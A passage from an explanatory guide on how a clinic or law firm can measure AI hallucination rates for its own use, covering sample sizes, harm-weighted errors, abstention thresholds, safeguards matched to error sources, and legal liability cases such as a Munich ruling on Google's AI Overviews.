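| General medicine | 60% | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Drug doses and interactions | 15% | 50% | 14% | 6% |
| Local referral rules | 25% | 30% | 6% | 8% |
| Overall, general test | | | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Overall, clinic | | | 9.2% | 6.4% |

Model A scores higher on the general test because it knows general medicine better, but model B does better at the clinic, where half the questions are about drugs.

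To find the shares, the clinic could collect a few hundred questions from a trial period, or use the ones that staff already put to the pharmacist. It should keep the original wording, because tidying the questions removes some of what makes them hard, such as abbreviations, missing details and false premises. Benchmark makers have good reason to tidy theirs, since a question with one right answer is easy to grade. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent to write the AA-Omniscience questions and to revise or drop the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. But a lawyer might well type the original question, and the best reply to that is to ask which case is meant.

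Every AA-Omniscience question is in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the scores can show about work in other languages. A clinic in Poland, for example, therefore has even more reason to write its own questions.

The test doesn't need to have the same proportions of question types as real use. The clinic can test 100 questions of each type, so it has enough of the rare ones, and then apply the weights from the formula.

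### How many answers to check

Small tests have wide margins of error. With 100 questions of each type, the 2.8-point gap between the two models at the clinic has a 95% margin of error of nearly 5 points, so model A could still be the better one. The clinic would need about 290 questions of each type to shrink the margin to the size of the gap.

The table shows what a test of a single model can establish, assuming its answers are independent. Where the model made no errors, the range is a one-sided 95% limit.

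| Answers checked | Errors found | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | up to 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 5–18% |
| 300 | 0 | up to 1% |
| 300 | 30 | 7–14% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8–12% |

As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is 3 divided by the number of answers. For 300 answers, the limit is 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that chance even smaller.

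These widths explain why Jackson and colleagues warn against using their public sample, which has about 100 questions per field, to measure results by field. Tests built for a profession can have even fewer questions per area. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 tasks across 24 practice areas, an average of five per area. A model that made no serious error in five tasks could still make one in up to 45% of tasks in that area. The test may be informative about legal work as a whole, but a firm that handles only tax disputes can learn little from it about tax.

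Answers from the same conversation aren't independent, which makes a test effectively smaller than it looks. If each conversation supplies *m* claims, and *ρ* measures how strongly those claims tend to be right or wrong together, then

effective sample size = number of claims / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The claims are independent when *ρ* is 0, and each conversation counts as a single observation when *ρ* is 1. HalluHard's 1,500 claims per field came from 100 conversations of 15 claims each. If *ρ* were 0.2, those claims would give only as much precision as about 395 independent claims, and the margin of error around a rate of 50% would be 4.9 points rather than the 2.5 points expected from 1,500 independent claims. Testers who don't know *ρ* can estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing whole conversations at random from their results and recalculating the rate each time.

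Repeating a test doesn't make up for having few questions. Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times and found that the scores barely changed. This is reassuring, but ten runs over the same 100 questions don't show how a model would do on other questions.

Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because the tester can ignore the questions that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose two models answer the same 300 questions. Both get the same 40 wrong, the first gets another 20 wrong, and the second gets another 8 wrong. Their error rates are 20% and 16%. If each model had answered a different set of 300 questions, a gap of that size could easily be chance. With shared questions, the comparison depends only on the 28 that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur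 less than 4% of the time.

### Weighing errors by harm

A wrong dose can injure a patient, while a wrong phone number usually wastes a minute. An error also does most of its damage when nobody notices it. For each type of error, a rough measure is therefore

expected harm = number of errors × chance that the reader misses one × cost of a missed error

The next table applies this to model B at the clinic. A correct answer is worth 1 unit, and the costs and the chances of missing an error are again invented.

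| Type of question | Errors per 1,000 questions | Missed by the reader | Cost of a missed error | Expected harm | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 10 | 25% | 20 | 50 | 83% |
| Drug doses and interactions | 30 | 40% | 100 | 1,200 | 98% |
| Local referral rules | 24 | 80% | 1 | 19 | 44% |

Drug questions account for 47% of the errors and 95% of the harm. Halving the mistakes about referral rules would lower the model's error rate by more than a percentage point and the harm by less than 1%. If staff caught 80% of the drug errors instead of 60%, the model's error rate would stay the same but the harm would fall by nearly half.

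The last column uses the same reasoning as the penalties for wrong answers discussed earlier. If a missed error costs *k* and the reader misses a share *m* of errors, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds

*t* = *mk* / (1 + *mk*)

For drug questions *mk* is 0.4 × 100 = 40, so *t* is 40/41, or about 98%. The formula leaves out the time staff lose on errors they catch, and including it would raise all three thresholds a little.

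Enforcing a threshold is harder than setting one, because the clinic would have to show that the model's answers to drug questions are right 98% of the time when its stated confidence is 98%. By the rule of thumb above, that takes about 125 such answers with no errors. If the clinic can't show this, it could send every drug question to a pharmacist or an approved reference work, whatever the model's stated confidence.

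Clinicians should judge how much harm each kind of error would do before anyone sees the results. The clinic could measure the chance of missing an error by giving staff practice drafts with planted mistakes and counting how many they find. Asking staff whether they check their drafts would be a poor substitute. The clinic should also repeat the test, because readers may check less carefully as a model improves. If the error rate halves but readers miss twice the proportion of errors, the harm stays the same.

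Some benchmarks include a crude version of this weighting. In Harvey LAB-AA, a piece of legal work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one serious enough to matter. That rule suits a document that a client will rely on, but it is probably too strict for a first draft that a lawyer will rewrite.

### Knowing more or abstaining more

Harm weights also help in choosing between a model that answers more questions correctly and one that abstains more. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon abstains more. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Combined with the upper limit of about 65% given earlier for its accuracy, this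 means Carbon gets between 45 and 65 of every 100 questions right and about 2 wrong.

Fable therefore gives between 14 and 34 more correct answers and about 10 more false ones. The two models are equally useful when

cost of a wrong answer = extra correct answers / extra wrong answers

By this calculation, the two models break even when one error offsets between 1.3 and 3.5 correct answers. In the clinic example, after allowing for errors that readers catch, one error offsets 40 correct answers for drug questions and 0.8 for referral rules. On these figures, Carbon would be the better choice for drugs and Fable for referral rules. The clinic would still have to measure both models on its own questions, because these counts come from a general test without documents or web search.

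Which model scores higher can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues deduct a full point for each wrong answer, but suggest that a later version of their score might deduct half a point. At launch, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort gave about 39 correct and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, while Claude 4.5 Haiku gave about 16 and 22. Haiku scores higher with a full-point penalty (−6 against −10), but GPT-5 scores higher with a half-point penalty (about 14 against 5).

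All of these scores count an abstention as zero. That is reasonable if a colleague or a search tool then finds the answer. But when no pharmacist is on duty at night, "I don't know" may leave a nurse to guess, and the clinic should then penalize abstentions.

### Matching safeguards to sources of error

The clinic can't look up whether a fact was in a commercial model's training data, but it can roughly sort errors by cause by running the failed questions again. It first supplies the passage that contains the right answer. If the model still gets the question wrong, it is probably misreading the text, and better search won't help. If the model now answers correctly, the clinic removes the passage and asks the question in several different wordings. An occasional right answer suggests the model learned the fact but often fails to recall it. Different wrong answers each time suggest a guess.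 The same wrong answer every time could come from a myth copied from the training data or a strong but false association.

This procedure gives an upper limit on how many errors each safeguard can remove, but it doesn't establish where an error came from. If supplying the right passage corrects 30 of 40 errors, even perfect retrieval would remove only three-quarters of them. A real search will miss some passages, and unsuitable documents may turn correct answers into wrong ones.

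| Source of the error | Safeguard | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the fact but gets it wrong (Type A) | Retrieval, or a second attempt to recall | Researchers have tested both, though retrieval without sorting errors by type |
| The model repeats a falsehood from its training data (Type B) | Sources that experts have vetted | Mostly a proposal |
| The model never saw the fact (Type C) | Abstention | Researchers have tested it on facts that models failed to answer, without searching the training data |
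| The model misreads the supplied text | A check of each claim against the source | Researchers have tested it on planted errors, with many false alarms |

The idea of matching remedies to the causes of hallucinations comes partly from Ravichander and colleagues, who present it as speculation. They think that reducing hallucinations will take several complementary methods, but they tested none. They also point out that models misread texts they are given in full, which retrieval can't fix.

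Later experiments support some of these pairings. The best evidence for a second recall attempt comes from Simhi and colleagues, who found that adding a request for accuracy corrected many errors on facts the models had learned but very few on facts they hadn't. In Gekhman's experiment, training models to say "I don't know" sharply reduced wrong answers but also eliminated some correct ones. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither involved a working clinic or law firm.

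Restricting the model to vetted sources has the weakest support. A model that can search only an approved formulary may plausibly stop repeating a myth about a drug, but that depends on it following the formulary when the formulary contradicts what it learned in training. The clinic can test this with little effort by collecting 50 common misconceptions in its field and asking the model about each one with the approved source supplied.

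Checking claims against their sources is the most direct safeguard for documents and summaries, but its main drawback is false alarms. In the test on legal briefs, GPT-5 found most of the planted errors, but more than half of its warnings were wrong. Staff may start to ignore the warnings if they find that most are false, so the clinic should measure how many errors staff catch when using the checker, because the checker's own detection rate will overstate the benefit.

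### Who answers for an error

A German ruling from May 2026 shows how a court may treat a company that publishes a model's false statements. The case began when someone searched Google for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, the model-written summary above the search results, answered yes. It described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes, and it linked the publisher to another company. None of the pages it cited made that connection, and the first article it listed didn't mention the publisher.

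On 28 May the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable and ordered it to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a related company. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. German law protects search engines that only list other people's pages, but the court decided that the overview was Google's own statement because it included conclusions that weren't in those pages.

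Two parts of the court's reasoning matter to anyone who deploys a model. Google argued that users could check the overview by following its links. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is usually still liable for it even if others can check it, and that an overview would be much less useful if readers always had to verify it. The court also found that Google could have compared the overview with the underlying pages. This comparison is the safeguard for misread sources in the table above, and it would have exposed the error in this case.

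The court considered whether a company might have to check a statement only after a complaint, but it didn't need to decide because the publishers had already complained. Google had replied to their email by pointing them to an online form, and they reported a similar overview eight days after their first letter. A company that deploys a model should therefore have someone who can receive a complaint, compare the answer with its sources and correct it quickly. The judges also noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, but it remains unclear whether a prominent warning would have changed the outcome.

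The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes related decisions from courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno argues that the principle extends to any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. That may be right, but the Munich case concerned false statements about businesses on a public search page, and it doesn't settle who is liable when a clinic's internal tool gives a nurse the wrong dose.

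Lawyers are already personally responsible for what they file. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal arguments. Penalties for unchecked AI citations can be large. Voss describes an order that fined two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. A vendor's promise gives little protection, as the lawyer who relied on LexisNexis' assurance discovered. A law firm's test should therefore cover the whole process up to the signature, including how often its lawyers open the cited cases.

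### Whether the test is worth its cost

One reasonable objection to all this testing is that expert time is expensive and the model may be out of date by the time the testing is done. At five minutes per claim, roughly the pace of the students who checked HalluHard's research answers, checking 300 answers with ten claims each would take 250 hours. Leading models are also overtaken quickly. The highest net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 at its launch in November 2025 to 44 for GPT-6 Astra, on a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, and to 67 for Fable 5.2 by December 2026, though these scores aren't strictly comparable because the question set changed.

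The objection is strongest against attempts to find the single best model. In tests of tax work, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, Stanford HAI found that as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 83% accuracy, a firm would need to ask each model about 2,600 questions, or somewhat fewer if it asks every model the same ones. Few firms would gain enough from the better model to justify a test that large.

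Most firms face the simpler decision of whether a given model is good enough for a given use. A few hundred questions can often settle that, especially if the firm concentrates on the errors that would do the most harm. Once the clinic has collected its questions, agreed on the answers and decided how much weight to give each kind of error, it can run a new model through the same test with little extra work.

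Automation can reduce the work further. The agent that Jackson and colleagues used takes facts from authoritative sources, writes questions about them and filters out those that are too easy, too similar or ambiguous. People then review the results. A clinic could do the same with its own guidelines whenever they change. The method suits short questions with one exact answer, such as a maximum dose, better than patient summaries, where someone has to judge whether an omission matters.

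The reference answers need updating too. A test that still uses last year's dosing guideline will mark answers that follow the new one as wrong, so each reference answer should carry a date and the name of someone responsible for it. The clinic should also keep its questions private, because a model that has trained on them will score higher than it would on similar questions it hasn't seen.

Checking has to continue after deployment, because users' questions change and vendors update their models. If the clinic checks 20 randomly chosen answers a week, it will check 260 in a quarter, and at model B's error rate of 6.4%, about 17 of them should contain an error. If it found 33, the rate would probably have risen, and the clinic could rerun the full test to find out which type of question was responsible.
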